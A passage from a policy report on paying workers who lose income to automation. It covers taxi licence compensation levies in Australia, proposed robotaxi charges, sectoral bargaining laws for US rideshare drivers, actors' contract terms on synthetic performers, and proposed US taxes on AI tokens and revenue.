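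The average of A$79,600 was far more than any musician got, but many owners had lost more. Taxi licences in Victoria sold for around A$500,000 at their peak in 2010–11 and for about A$175,000 in April 2016. Someone who had borrowed A$300,000 to buy one could put the whole A$100,000 towards the loan and still owe A$200,000. The inquiry heard from people who had sold their homes, had counted on the licence as their pension, or owed tax on the compensation. A legal centre that helped 155 people apply to the hardship fund judged about 120 of them to be in fairly serious trouble. The inquiry recommended free counselling and asked the government to check the tax treatment before designing another scheme.

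New South Wales introduced a A$1 charge in 2018 to fund up to A$250 million in assistance. By June 2022 the charge had raised more than A$259 million, of which licence holders had received A$145 million, according to the Newcastle Herald. In September 2022 the government announced that it would keep the charge until 2029 and pay licence holders another A$500 million. Owners in Sydney were to get A$100,000 per licence for up to six licences.

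They wanted more. The New Daily's *Higher taxi plate levy proposed in New South Wales* reports that within two months the government raised the payment to A$150,000 per Sydney licence, the total cost to A$905 million and the charge to A$1.20 a ride, and extended the charge to 2030. Parliament passed the package later that month. The price of a Sydney licence had fallen from A$220,000 in December 2015 to about A$30,000, so the payment covered nearly 80% of that fall. The payment per licence was still the same whether the owner had paid far more than A$220,000 at the peak or bought cheaply decades earlier.

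The growth from A$250 million to A$905 million is consistent with capture. A few thousand licence holders each stood to gain tens of thousands of dollars, while a passenger who took 50 rides a year paid an extra A$10. The licence holders also had a reasonable case, though. The transport minister, David Elliott, accepted that other industries had had to adapt without compensation, but said none of them had bought costly licences from the state. Uber called the charge a tax on its passengers, but taxi passengers pay it too, so the taxi trade helps to fund its own compensation.

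Charges of this kind are also hard to end. Victoria's law set no end date for its charge. The State Revenue Office's *Commercial passenger vehicle service levy* now lists the rate as A$1.20, rising each year with consumer prices, and includes better services for disabled passengers among its uses. The Northern Territory spent its A$1 charge mainly on lower licence fees and never used it for compensation. Western Australia took 10% of booked fares, up to A$10, and expected to stop after about four years, once the charge had covered the cost of buying back licences. A percentage charge is easier on short rides than a flat A$1, which is an eighth of an A$8 fare but only a sixtieth of an A$60 one.

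### Drivers who did not own a licence

Victoria made its main payments to licence owners, so drivers who leased a licence or drove someone else's taxi received none of that money, even though they lost fares to Uber just as owner-drivers did. The parliamentary inquiry noted that the law did not mention drivers, although a sharp increase in their number had reduced their incomes. South Australia offered people who leased licences A$50 a week for up to 11 months, or about A$2,400 in total, while owners received A$30,000 per licence.

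Australian governments compensated people for lost property rather than lost work. This made the scheme easy to run, because a register showed who owned each licence and nobody had to find out how many fares Uber had taken from whom. It also meant that an investor who had never driven a taxi could collect several payments, while the driver who leased a licence from him got nothing.

Drivers did better in court, where they could sue Uber. The company had started in several states before ride-hailing was legal there, and taxi owners, operators and drivers brought a class action over their lost income. More than 8,000 people joined, and in 2024 Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million to settle. The settlement came just before the trial, so no court decided whether breaking the licensing rules made Uber liable to its competitors. Drivers have no such claim against a robotaxi company that waited for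 its permit.

### Robotaxi charges proposed in 2026

Ride-hailing drivers may be losing fares to driverless cars. In *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, Tidmarsh (2026) reports that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since the arrival of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. The figures come from Gridwise, whose app drivers use to track their earnings. Waymo may not have caused the decline, because the number of human drivers and the demand for rides also change.

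Waymo began carrying passengers in Atlanta through Uber's app in June 2025. In August 2026, the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union asked the city council to charge a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for job training and other help for drivers. The union had collected no hard data on lost income and relied on drivers' complaints and screenshots of earnings from a group chat (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

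The sums would be small at first. Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by then. If the average ride is five miles, that makes about 1.1 million rides in 14 months, and the fee would have raised between $540,000 and $1.1 million. If 10,000 drivers, a hypothetical number, shared the money equally, each would get $54 to $108.

Washington, D.C., came closer to adopting a charge. The *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (Council of the District of Columbia, 2026), a bill that Councilmember Charles Allen introduced in May, would have let robotaxis carry paying passengers in the city and taxed them 15 cents for every mile they drove. After the costs of running the programme, half of the money would have gone to public transport and half to education and training for ride-hailing drivers who had lost work to robotaxis or were at risk of losing it. In November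 Allen published a weaker version, which Rogers (2026) describes in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*.

| | Washington, May 2026 | Washington, November 2026 | Atlanta drivers' request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge base | Miles driven by robotaxis | Miles driven by robotaxis | Robotaxi rides |
| Rate | 15 cents | 7.5 cents | 50 cents to $1 |
| Cost of a first permit | $6 million per company | $15,000 per company and $750 per vehicle | None proposed |
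| Drivers' part of the money | Half, after costs | A quarter, after costs, for three years | All |
| What drivers would get | Education and training | Retraining for jobs in the robotaxi industry | Training and other help |

If four companies each ran 200 cars, the limit per company in both versions, and each car averaged 150 miles a day, they would drive about 44 million miles a year. At 15 cents a mile, the tax would raise $6.6 million, and the drivers' half would be $3.3 million. Unions told the council that job losses could affect about 35,000 gig workers in the city, according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that followed the hearing. The drivers' half of the tax would pay for $94 of training for each of them. The original permit fees, $2 million a year from each company, would have raised more than the tax and added another $114 per worker.

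Under the November version, mileage charges on the same cars would raise $3.3 million. The drivers' 25% share would be about $820,000, or $23 per worker, plus a little from the smaller permit fees. After three years, their share would go to transport for disabled people instead. The limit on the number of robotaxis would make them spread gradually, so drivers could lose most of their fares after the payments had ended.

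### Miles or rides

Allen wanted to charge by the mile mainly because of traffic. Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026) reports that he wanted to discourage companies from sending empty cars around the city. At 15 cents a mile, a company owes $1.20 if its robotaxi drives three miles empty to pick up a passenger and then five miles with the passenger on board. If the car is already waiting around the corner from the passenger, the company owes 75 cents. A fee per ride would be the same in both cases. Business and community groups asked for a fee per ride at the July hearing, and robotaxi companies objected to the 15-cent charge.

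For a compensation fund, rides are a better base than miles. A human driver loses a fare when a passenger takes a robotaxi, no matter how far the car drove to pick her up. The mileage charge also raises less money if it succeeds in reducing empty driving. Both bases are easy to measure, because robotaxis record where they go and the bill required companies to report their miles every quarter, separated into miles with passengers, miles on the way to a pick-up and all others.

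The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours robotaxis, objected that the tax would fall only on robotaxis. Its *Testimony* (2026) puts the city's petrol tax at about 1.4 cents a mile, less than a tenth of the proposed charge, and cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25 million miles. The institute asked the council to charge human and automated rides equally, arguing that both add to congestion and that a special tax would discourage the safer option. Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that a human ride-hailing service pays $5,500 in permit application fees, and that it was unclear whether robotaxis would also owe the city's existing 6% tax on gross revenue.

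If the purpose is to reduce traffic, the institute is right that the tax should cover every car. But an equal charge would make little sense as compensation, because it would also tax trips by the human drivers it was supposed to help.

### Training or cash

The think tanks were most sceptical about the training. Pombo (2026), in *Comment on the Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*, cites a review of 40 programmes outside the United States, which raised employment by only 2.6 percentage points on average, and an American analysis that found no significant effect on earnings. Such programmes usually prepare people for a full-time job, but Lyft's published figures for 2024 show that 88% of its drivers drove for it less than 20 hours a week, and 91% had another job or were studying. Pombo would therefore spend all of the money on public transport or return it to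 passengers through lower fares.

Lyft's figures probably make driving look more casual than it is, because many of its drivers also work for Uber and Lyft's data leaves out those hours. A headcount also treats somebody who drives on Saturday evenings the same as somebody who drives 50 hours a week, although the second driver will lose much more to robotaxis.

The Institute for Progress shared these doubts but asked the council to give drivers cash and let them decide whether to retrain. It wanted to limit the money to people who had earned most of their income from driving, judged by their past work so that nobody would sign up as a driver just to claim. Driving income would be easy to check because Uber and Lyft know what they have paid each driver, but the city would need tax returns to check other income. The institute also warned against repeating Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal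 programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, in which complicated rules kept people waiting for months.

Pombo doubts that anyone could identify the displaced drivers, who are as hard to pick out as the freelancers who lost jobs to AI. When robotaxis take some rides, every driver waits a little longer between fares, and a few quit or never start. The institute's test avoids this problem only because it does not require proof of cause. It would pay a full-time driver whether robotaxis had taken his fares or he had found a better job.

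Minneapolis has instead considered an ordinance that would require companies to put a human safety monitor in each robotaxi and pay at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). Assuming, for illustration, a wage of $16 an hour and two rides an hour, this would cost $8 a ride, many times what Atlanta's drivers asked for. Unlike a levy, it would give a few hundred people a proper wage. Everyone else who had driven for Uber or Lyft would get nothing, and passengers would pay for work that the car no longer needed. The musicians' union similarly used to demand stand-by players at radio stations, and Petrillo admitted to the Senate that some of those practices had gone too far.

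### The vote in Washington

Labour unions and ride-hailing drivers were among the main opponents of Allen's original bill, even though it set aside money for drivers. On the figures above, a full-time driver could lose thousands of dollars in fares but would get training worth at most a couple of hundred dollars a year. He loses nothing to robotaxis in the city while they cannot legally carry paying passengers there. Musicians and dockworkers won their royalties because companies could not make records or unload ships without them. A robotaxi company needs no drivers, so the drivers' only leverage is political, and they lose most of it once the city has issued the permits. In some states, such as Texas, cities may not regulate self-driving cars at all.

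Allen's revised bill tried to win the unions over by giving drivers a right to bargain collectively, which would have been worth more to them than the retraining money. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that the council's transport committee voted the bill down on 12 November 2026, three days after the date on the new version, so the offer was never tested. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that job losses and public safety had dominated the debate. Bills in Washington lapse when the council's two-year term ends at the turn of the year, so a supporter would have to reintroduce the charge in 2027. Rogers had expected paid rides to start no earlier than 2028 even if the bill passed.

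## Sectoral bargaining for people who are not employees

American musicians and dockworkers won their royalties because their unions could stop work. Uber drivers and freelance translators could try something similar by agreeing to refuse work below a minimum price. But the law generally treats each of them as a separate business, and businesses can break competition law by agreeing on prices. The European Commission and three American states have recently begun to allow such agreements. The states chose sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement sets terms for all firms and workers in an industry. A company bound by the agreement becomes a counterparty, and the agreement could require it to pay for lost work as well as for work done.

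### When freelancers agree on a price

In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people accused of crimes, stopped taking new cases. The city had been paying them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work, and it soon raised the fee to $35. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices, even though they mostly worked alone and the old fees were low. If employees had done the same thing, it would have been a strike, which American antitrust law allows.

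Federal labour law also obliges employers to negotiate with a union their employees have chosen, but it excludes independent contractors (MacDonald and Ring, *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Sign Up for Unionization*). Contractors may sometimes have the antitrust exemption, however. In 2022 a federal appeals court sided with Puerto Rican jockeys who had refused to race for the pay on offer, reasoning that they were selling only their labour. That reasoning may not cover a driver who also supplies a car.

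European competition law has caused similar trouble. In 2004 Ireland's competition authority objected to a union agreement on minimum fees for self-employed voice-over actors. The Irish parliament did not exempt voice-over actors, session musicians and freelance journalists until 2017.

### Two ways to make bargaining lawful

An American state may replace competition with regulation and let private parties take part in setting prices, provided that it has a clear policy of allowing this and actively supervises the result. Seattle tried to rely on this rule in 2015 with an ordinance that let drivers bargain with Uber and Lyft over pay. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the ordinance did not qualify, because Washington State had neither authorised the price-fixing nor supervised it.

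Newer laws therefore require a state official to approve the agreement. In Massachusetts, under *An Act Giving Transportation Network Drivers the Option to Form a Union*, an agreement between the union and the companies is only a recommendation until the state's Secretary of Labor approves it.

This route works only while drivers remain contractors. If the federal government and the courts decided they were employees, federal labour law would probably displace the state laws. The Center for American Progress, which campaigns for these laws, considers that unlikely in *New Illinois Law Continues Momentum for Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining*. MacDonald and Ring, who write for a law firm that represents employers, expect antitrust and constitutional challenges as well.

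In September 2022, the European Commission published guidelines on solo self-employed people, who have no employees and live mainly from their own labour. It said that competition law does not forbid them to make collective agreements on working conditions if they are in a position comparable to employees. This covers people who earn at least half of their work income from one client, who work side by side with the client's employees, or who work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also promised not to act against agreements between other solo self-employed people and a client with at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover.

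A translator whose largest client provides 30% of her income is not dependent in this sense, but she and her colleagues could still negotiate with a translation agency that has 50 staff, both over her rates and over the conditions on which the agency may stop using her. However, the guidelines do not oblige the agency to negotiate and do not bind national courts. The American state laws cover far fewer occupations but require the companies to negotiate.

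Since 1974, Germany has let unions sign collective agreements for freelancers who depend on one client for more than half of their income, or for a third in journalism and the arts. At some public broadcasters, these agreements require notice before the broadcaster ends or sharply reduces a regular freelancer's work. A narrator who loses her work to a synthetic voice can rely on such a rule without proving that AI was the reason. But public broadcasters are unusually good clients to bargain with, because they are large, permanent and likely to keep hiring freelancers.

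### How Massachusetts drivers got a union

In November 2024, Massachusetts voters approved a law allowing ride-hailing drivers to unionize, with 53.9% of the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drivers in Massachusetts Win Right to Unionize* (2024). The process begins when each ride-hailing company submits its quarterly report of drivers who have completed at least five rides in the past six months. The state counts those above the median number of rides, about half of those reported, as active drivers.

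A union that signs up 5% of active drivers, or 1,750 people in this example, receives contact details for every active driver. This matters because drivers have no shared workplace and mostly don't know each other. The App Drivers Union had reached this threshold by December 2025, according to the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*.

A union can represent every driver in the state without an election if 25% of active drivers, about 8,750, support it. If fewer than half support it, the state waits seven days, then holds an election if a rival union also shows 25% support or if 25% of active drivers object to having any union. The department certified the App Drivers Union on 22 May 2026 to represent drivers for Uber, Lyft and three smaller companies. This bargaining unit of about 70,000 drivers could be the largest new one in the private sector since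 workers at Ford's River Rouge plant unionised in 1941, according to the Center for American Progress' *Fast Facts About Massachusetts Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining*.

All the companies must then bargain over pay, benefits and working conditions. Unless they form an association to negotiate, a deal needs the approval of at least two companies that together provide 80% of the rides. Drivers who completed at least 100 trips in the previous quarter (about eight a week) then vote on it. If most of those voting accept, the Secretary of Labor takes comments for up to 30 days and has another 60 to decide whether to approve the deal. The approved terms cover every driver, including those who never joined the union, for up to three years. Union dues are voluntary.

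If the two sides have no deal 180 days after certification, either can ask for a mediator, and later for an arbitrator. Before arbitration begins, drivers vote on whether to accept it or remove the union. The arbitrator must consider whether drivers earn enough to live without public benefits and what the companies can afford. The Secretary of Labor has to approve the arbitrator's terms too. Arbitration is the most valuable part of the law for drivers because it can produce a contract the companies would never have signed, even if the drivers are too scattered to strike effectively.

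### What the drivers are asking for

The two sides started talks in August and had no contract when the 180 days ended on 18 November 2026. *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* (Solis, 2026) reports that by mid-November they had a tentative deal on grievances and arbitration but disagreed about deactivation, which means shutting a driver out of the app. They had not yet discussed pay.

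*Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Rally for First-Ever Union Contract* (Marinelli, 2026) reports that the union was about to demand 80% of each fare for drivers, plus payment for time and mileage. Victoria Acosta, one of the union's leaders, told Marinelli that a 30-minute trip of 20 miles now pays $18. That is $36 an hour, above the $32.50 that Uber and Lyft guaranteed in a 2024 settlement with the state. But the guarantee counts only time spent driving to a pick-up and carrying a passenger. If Acosta spends another half hour waiting and returning empty, she earns $18 an hour before petrol, insurance and repairs. With a hypothetical fare of $40, an 80% share would give her $32 for the same trip.

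A larger share of the fare doesn't help a driver who can no longer get rides. To help her, the contract would have to include severance pay or a fund. Under the law, the arbitrator must consider a portable benefits fund, which would take payments from each company a driver works for. The union could ask for such a fund to cover lost work, although that purpose isn't mentioned in the law. If the companies paid 25 cents for each of 80 million human-driven rides a year (both figures are invented), the fund would receive $20 million a year. If robotaxis then took half of the rides, it would receive $10 million a year while more drivers needed help.

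Some supporters of the drivers think the drivers should have won employee status first. Fong (2026), in *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, worries that unions are legitimising a business model that doesn't guarantee drivers a minimum wage for all their working time. He prefers the approach of British Columbia, which changed its law in 2023 to treat platform workers as employees. A thousand Uber drivers in Victoria then unionised and won a contract in April 2026, the first of its kind in North America. Madland, a researcher at the Center for American Progress who supports the Massachusetts law, agrees that drivers should be employees but sees no quick way to achieve this. The Massachusetts attorney general spent four years suing Uber and Lyft over the question and settled without resolving it.

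### California and Illinois

California passed a similar law in October 2025. It differs from the Massachusetts law most on pay. In 2020, California voters set minimum standards for app-based drivers and limited what the state could add to them. The arbitrator can therefore recommend earnings above those standards, but the companies may refuse.

| | Massachusetts | California |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed to get contact details | 5% of active drivers | 10% of active drivers |
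| Support needed for certification without an election | 25% | 30% |
| Companies that must bargain | All | The largest, with 95% of rides between them |
| Arbitrator's power over pay | Can set it, if the state approves | Can only recommend more than the legal minimum |
| Length of an agreement | Up to three years | Three to five years |

The governor of Illinois signed a third law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act*, on 7 August 2026 (Hancock, Moore and Nowicki, 2026, *Rideshare unionization, drug-pricing oversight, plastic pellet and light pollution bills become law*). When a small company grows into the group of companies that together provide 95% of rides, the Act immediately binds it to any existing agreement, so a newcomer can't undercut the others for long.

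Illinois also makes the companies pay 4 cents a ride into a state grant programme for the drivers' union, and forbids them to pass the cost on to passengers, according to Heartland Signal's *Illinois legislature wraps 2026 with $55.9 billion budget, new corporate taxes* (2026). At 100 million rides a year (an invented number), this would raise $4 million annually. The money makes it easier to run a union whose members come and go. But it goes to the union rather than to drivers who have lost work, and it gives the union an income that doesn't depend on how many drivers choose to pay dues.

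By the campaigns' own figures, the three laws cover about 970,000 drivers, 800,000 of them in California. Drivers in California were still trying to get a union certified in August, and bargaining had begun only in Massachusetts.

### Whether drivers can bargain over robotaxis

The Massachusetts law does not mention robotaxis. The union could argue that replacing drivers affects their terms and conditions of work, and precedents about employees would give that argument some support. American employers often have to bargain before subcontracting their employees' work. Even when they can close part of a business without bargaining over the decision, they generally have to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay. The state board could follow these precedents but doesn't have to. Illinois lists pay, benefits, deactivation and transparency about earnings as subjects of bargaining but,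 like Massachusetts, leaves room for others.

California's law is much less favourable. The California Legislature's *AB-1340 Transportation network company drivers* (2025) gives each company exclusive control over its product, pricing, algorithm, operations and areas of service, and no agreement may interfere with that control. A union could hardly demand a limit on how many robotaxis Uber sends to passengers. It might still get a payment, because the law requires agreements to address contributions to a fund for drivers' benefits and services unless both sides waive the subject. But the law defines a driver as someone who uses a personal vehicle to carry the app's passengers, so the companies could object to paying people who have stopped driving.

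California's law covers companies that connect passengers with human drivers, and only in their dealings with those drivers, so it doesn't cover a company that runs only driverless cars. The union has nobody to bargain with when a passenger orders a Waymo through Waymo's own app, though Uber is at least a party to the talks if the same car comes through Uber's app.

California gave bus drivers more. According to AGORA's summary, *California AB 96* (2023) requires public transport employers to notify unions ten months before buying autonomous vehicle technology that affects jobs. The unions can then bargain over how the employer introduces the technology, retraining, and the transition for workers. Those drivers have a public employer that still needs them during the changeover and cannot move its buses elsewhere.

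### Actors and synthetic performers

Film and television actors are the best test of how much bargaining can win, because they should be better placed than any other group of irregular workers to make companies pay for replacing them. They move from job to job like freelancers, but American law normally treats them as employees on each production, so competition law doesn't stop them from bargaining collectively. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiates with the major studios as a group, and its members struck for 118 days in 2023.

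Actors have won protections where AI copies a particular person. Under their union's 2023 film and television contract, a studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica of her and has to pay for using it. The union's 2025 commercials contract also provides for consent and payment. A synthetic performer, by contrast, looks like a real person but not like anyone identifiable. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress that a production company presented in 2025. No actor can refuse consent for a character that is not based on her, even if she would otherwise have got the part.

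Under the 2023 contract, a studio that wanted to put a synthetic performer in a role it would otherwise have given to a human had to notify the union and bargain with it. The bargaining was over payment, "if any", so the studio could end up paying nothing.

In the 2026 negotiations, SAG-AFTRA asked the studios to pay into a fund whenever a synthetic performer took a role. The studios refused. The 2026 contract instead contains a test of "significant additional value" for synthetic performers, along with notice, bargaining and arbitration. The union can go to arbitration if talks fail, but it has to pursue each case, whereas a fixed payment would have been due for every synthetic role. At a hypothetical $4,000 a role, 500 synthetic roles a year would have brought in $2 million, which the fund could have paid to actors who never knew they had missed a part.

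The union has less leverage in commercials, although its contract there also deals with AI. A studio that makes a film with one synthetic character usually still needs human actors for the others. An advertiser may need only one actor for a 30-second commercial, and if it generates that person, it needs no union members on the set. It can also hire a production company that never signed the union's contract.

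### What sectoral agreements do to pay and jobs

In countries where sectoral bargaining is normal, it covers workers who would never have organised firm by firm. In France, collective agreements cover more than nine in ten employees, although only about one in ten belongs to a union. In the United States, agreements cover about 12%. These figures describe employees, and much less is known about how such systems work for the self-employed.

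Sectoral agreements usually set a minimum wage that firms can exceed. David Card and Ana Rute Cardoso (2022) matched Portuguese workers to the wage floors in their agreements and found that a typical worker earned about 20% more than the floor. When a floor rises, many workers already earn more than the new minimum, and firms can absorb part of the increase by letting the gap between wages and the floor shrink.

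Agreements can also reduce employment, especially when large firms negotiate terms that small ones have to follow. Jeremy Magruder (2012) compared neighbouring South African districts where an industry's agreement did and did not apply. The agreements raised wages by 10–21% and reduced employment in the industry by 8–13%, with most of the losses at small firms. Portugal's government extended agreements to whole sectors at irregular times, which Pedro Martins (2021) used to estimate the effects. Employment in those sectors fell by about 2% in the four months after an extension, mainly because firms hired fewer people, while the number of independent contractors tended to rise. The rise in contractors supports including them in an agreement, since firms can otherwise avoid its terms by using them.

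However, the OECD compared its member countries from 1980 onwards and found higher employment where unions and employers coordinated wages across sectors than where each firm bargained alone. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the South African boundaries or the Portuguese timing. Still, it suggests that sectoral bargaining need not reduce employment if the negotiators take the wider economy into account.

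The closest recent American case is fast food in California, where a law raised the minimum wage at large chains to $20 an hour in April 2024. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy found that average pay rose by 18%, prices rose by about 3.7% and employment did not fall. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer compared the state's fast-food employment with the rest of the country's and estimated a loss of about 18,000 jobs, or around 3%. Both estimates imply that most workers kept their jobs and earned more. The law also created a council of workers' and employers' representatives to set later standards, but Fong reports that it hasn't met for over a year because the governor hasn't appointed a chair.

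### The employers' objections

Uber and Lyft say they want to keep rides affordable, and higher pay for drivers could well raise fares. If drivers receive $10 of a $20 fare and their pay rises by 20%, passing on the whole cost would raise the fare by $2, or 10%, and some passengers would take fewer rides. Supporters of sectoral bargaining reply that every ride-hailing company would face the same increase, so none could gain by paying its drivers less.

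That reply is weaker once robotaxis arrive, because a company without drivers doesn't pay the increase. A better contract for human drivers then makes them more expensive relative to machines, which is the opposite of what a charge on robotaxi rides does. Drivers still have reason to refuse low pay, since robotaxis may replace them anyway and they would at least have earned more in the meantime. But the higher relative cost gives a union with members to protect a reason to want robotaxis included in the agreement, or a separate charge on them.

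Opponents also object that a minority decides for everyone. LRI Online's *Sectoral Bargaining Strikes Again* notes that a quarter of active drivers is only about an eighth of all drivers, and that the rest are bound by the result. Athol Daily News' *Question 3* reports that opponents in the 2024 campaign said 2½% of drivers could force unionisation. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of the active half is 2½% of all drivers, but that many drivers can only trigger an election, which the union then has to win.

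The criticism of the one-eighth rule is fairer. Federal law requires majority support before a union can represent anyone. Supporters of the lower threshold answer that nobody could find and persuade half of a workforce that changes every week, and that drivers can vote on the contract. That vote protects regular drivers reasonably well, but it does less for someone who makes five trips a week, because she falls short of the 100 trips a quarter needed to vote. If the union accepted lower pay for short shifts in exchange for better benefits for full-time drivers, she could not vote against it. For automation compensation, though, giving regular drivers more say is not obviously wrong, since they have the most income to lose.

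### Clients who have no reason to negotiate

A union can bargain only with a firm that wants something from its members. Uber needs drivers until robotaxis can replace them, and a studio needs actors for most of its roles. But a manufacturer that now uses an AI service to translate its manuals no longer needs translators, so it would be unaffected if every translator in the country refused to work for it.

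Drivers also benefit from geography, because their work can't be done from abroad and Massachusetts can bind every company whose drivers pick up passengers there. Translations and logos are easy to buy from other countries. If French translators and agencies agreed on a minimum of 12 cents a word, a client could go to a Moroccan agency that charges six cents, or to an AI service that charges almost nothing. Bangladeshi logo designers could not keep to their unwritten minimum price even among themselves, and no association represented their clients in negotiations.

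Freelance platforms are easier to find than their clients. A union could bargain with Upwork or Fiverr over commissions and closed accounts, and the European Commission's guidelines would protect such an agreement in Europe. But the platform does not decide whether a client hires anyone. If it had to pay severance whenever a regular client left, it would probably recover the money by charging higher commissions to the freelancers who still had work.

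Freelancers therefore have to bargain while their clients still need them, because a translation agency that has already switched to AI has no reason to negotiate. One that expects to use human translators for another five years might agree to give three months' notice, or to pay regular translators whose work it cuts by half, in return for stable rates until then.

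## Taxes on AI use and AI revenue

A government can tax what a manufacturer pays for an AI service that has replaced translators, even though those translators cannot bargain with the manufacturer. Members of the US Congress proposed several such taxes in 2026.

A higher tax on profits would raise little from the best-known AI developers for now. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Most new proposals therefore tax things a company has before it makes a profit, such as chips, electricity or sales.

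Displaced workers would have to compete with the treasury for revenue from an AI tax. The US government expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and only $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If AI replaces many wage earners, the treasury will want the AI tax revenue to replace lost payroll taxes.

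### Six possible charge bases

| Charge base | Who files | What the tax office measures | How a payer could shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip importers or data-centre operators | AI chips bought | Keep old chips longer, or rent capacity abroad |
| Electricity | Data-centre operators | Kilowatt-hours | Install more efficient chips, or build abroad |
| Compute | Cloud companies or AI developers | Calculations performed | Use smaller models |
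| Tokens | AI providers or cloud companies | Number or value of tokens | Under-report, or stop pricing by the token |
| AI revenue | Companies that sell AI | Sales | Sell AI as part of something else |
| Company shares | AI companies | Shares in issue | Keep AI sales below the threshold |

Chips and electricity are the easiest things to measure for a tax on AI, because few companies buy AI chips in bulk and every large data centre has an electricity meter. But a company pays a chip tax only when it buys the chip. The tax would raise a lot of money while many data centres were being built and little afterwards, even if translators went on losing clients to AI for years.

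Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with a capacity above one megawatt. A 100-megawatt centre running at 80% of capacity uses about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, so it would owe $7 million. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of American data centres' use in 2023, so the projection may be low. The tax would also fall on data centres that store photographs or stream films, since a meter reading doesn't show what the electricity was for. Countries that import their AI would raise almost nothing by taxing either chips or electricity.

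A compute tax comes closer to measuring AI use. A language model performs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion calculations per token and one with 10 billion needs about 20 billion. If both translate a manual well enough, the provider can cut its tax by 90% by using the smaller one, even though the translator loses the same job either way.

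Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make this objection to a compute tax and propose taxing tokens instead. In their example, a provider halves the number of calculations it needs to write the code for a website. Its compute tax also halves, although the code displaces as much human work as before. A token tax would stay the same because the number of tokens doesn't change.

A token tax can be a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, suggested "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data that large AI companies process. If a unit is one token, even a tenth of a cent comes to $1,000 per million tokens, while providers commonly charge a few dollars for that many. Even a much lower fixed charge would become too high as prices fell. At 10 cents per million tokens, the tax is 5% of a $2 price, but 50% once the price falls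 to 20 cents. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that opposes the tax, says token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year, though a far slower fall would cause the same problem.

Irwin and colleagues recommend a percentage tax, which avoids this. But if a provider halves its costs and passes the saving on, the tax per token also halves, so the tax loses much of the stability they claim for it. It is also almost the same as a tax on AI revenue. The two differ mainly when a company processes tokens without selling them separately, as with a free chatbot.

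### The House bill

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 6 August 2026. Large AI companies would work out two taxes each year and pay the larger:

Tax = the larger of (t × V) and (s × R)

V is the fair market value of the tokens the company processed. R is its revenue from AI services plus certain sales to affiliated companies. The token rate t starts at 2% and the revenue rate s at 3%, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA. Those rates apply while the U-4 measure of unemployment is 5% or less. Above 5%, both rise under formulas in the bill.

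Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services to customers and $1 billion to its affiliates. It processes tokens worth $14 billion at market prices, because it also runs a free chatbot and uses AI in its own products. The token tax is 2% of $14 billion, or $280 million. The revenue tax is 3% of $11 billion, or $330 million. The company owes the larger amount, $330 million. If unemployment rose enough to double both rates (a step invented for this example), it would owe $660 million.

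The company could try to reduce the tax by moving AI into its office software and attributing more of the price to the software. If its reported AI revenue fell from $11 billion to $6 billion, the revenue tax would drop to $180 million. But the token tax would still be $280 million, so the company would save $50 million instead of $150 million. The token tax is larger than the revenue tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue.

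In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar gave a different reason for using two measures, which was to stop companies from reducing their tax by changing the definition of a token. In May, Casar's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) had proposed counting computing power alongside tokens for the same purpose. Revenue is a better second measure because auditors already check it.

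### A trigger that misses part-time losses

The U-4 rate counts people without work who are looking for it, plus those who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs for them. Anyone who did even one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. A freelance translator who has lost half her clients still counts as employed, and so does a driver who earns half as much in the same hours. If AI mostly takes some of people's work but not all of it, as it has on the freelance platforms, the tax rate could stay at its starting level while their losses grow.

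A broader official measure, U-6, adds people who work part-time because they cannot find full-time work. It would count the translator if she now works 20 hours a week and wants 40, but not if she works 40 hours at half her old rate. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study lower pay, shorter hours and temporary work caused by AI. A later Congress could use the resulting data to write a better trigger, but separating AI from other causes would still be a problem.

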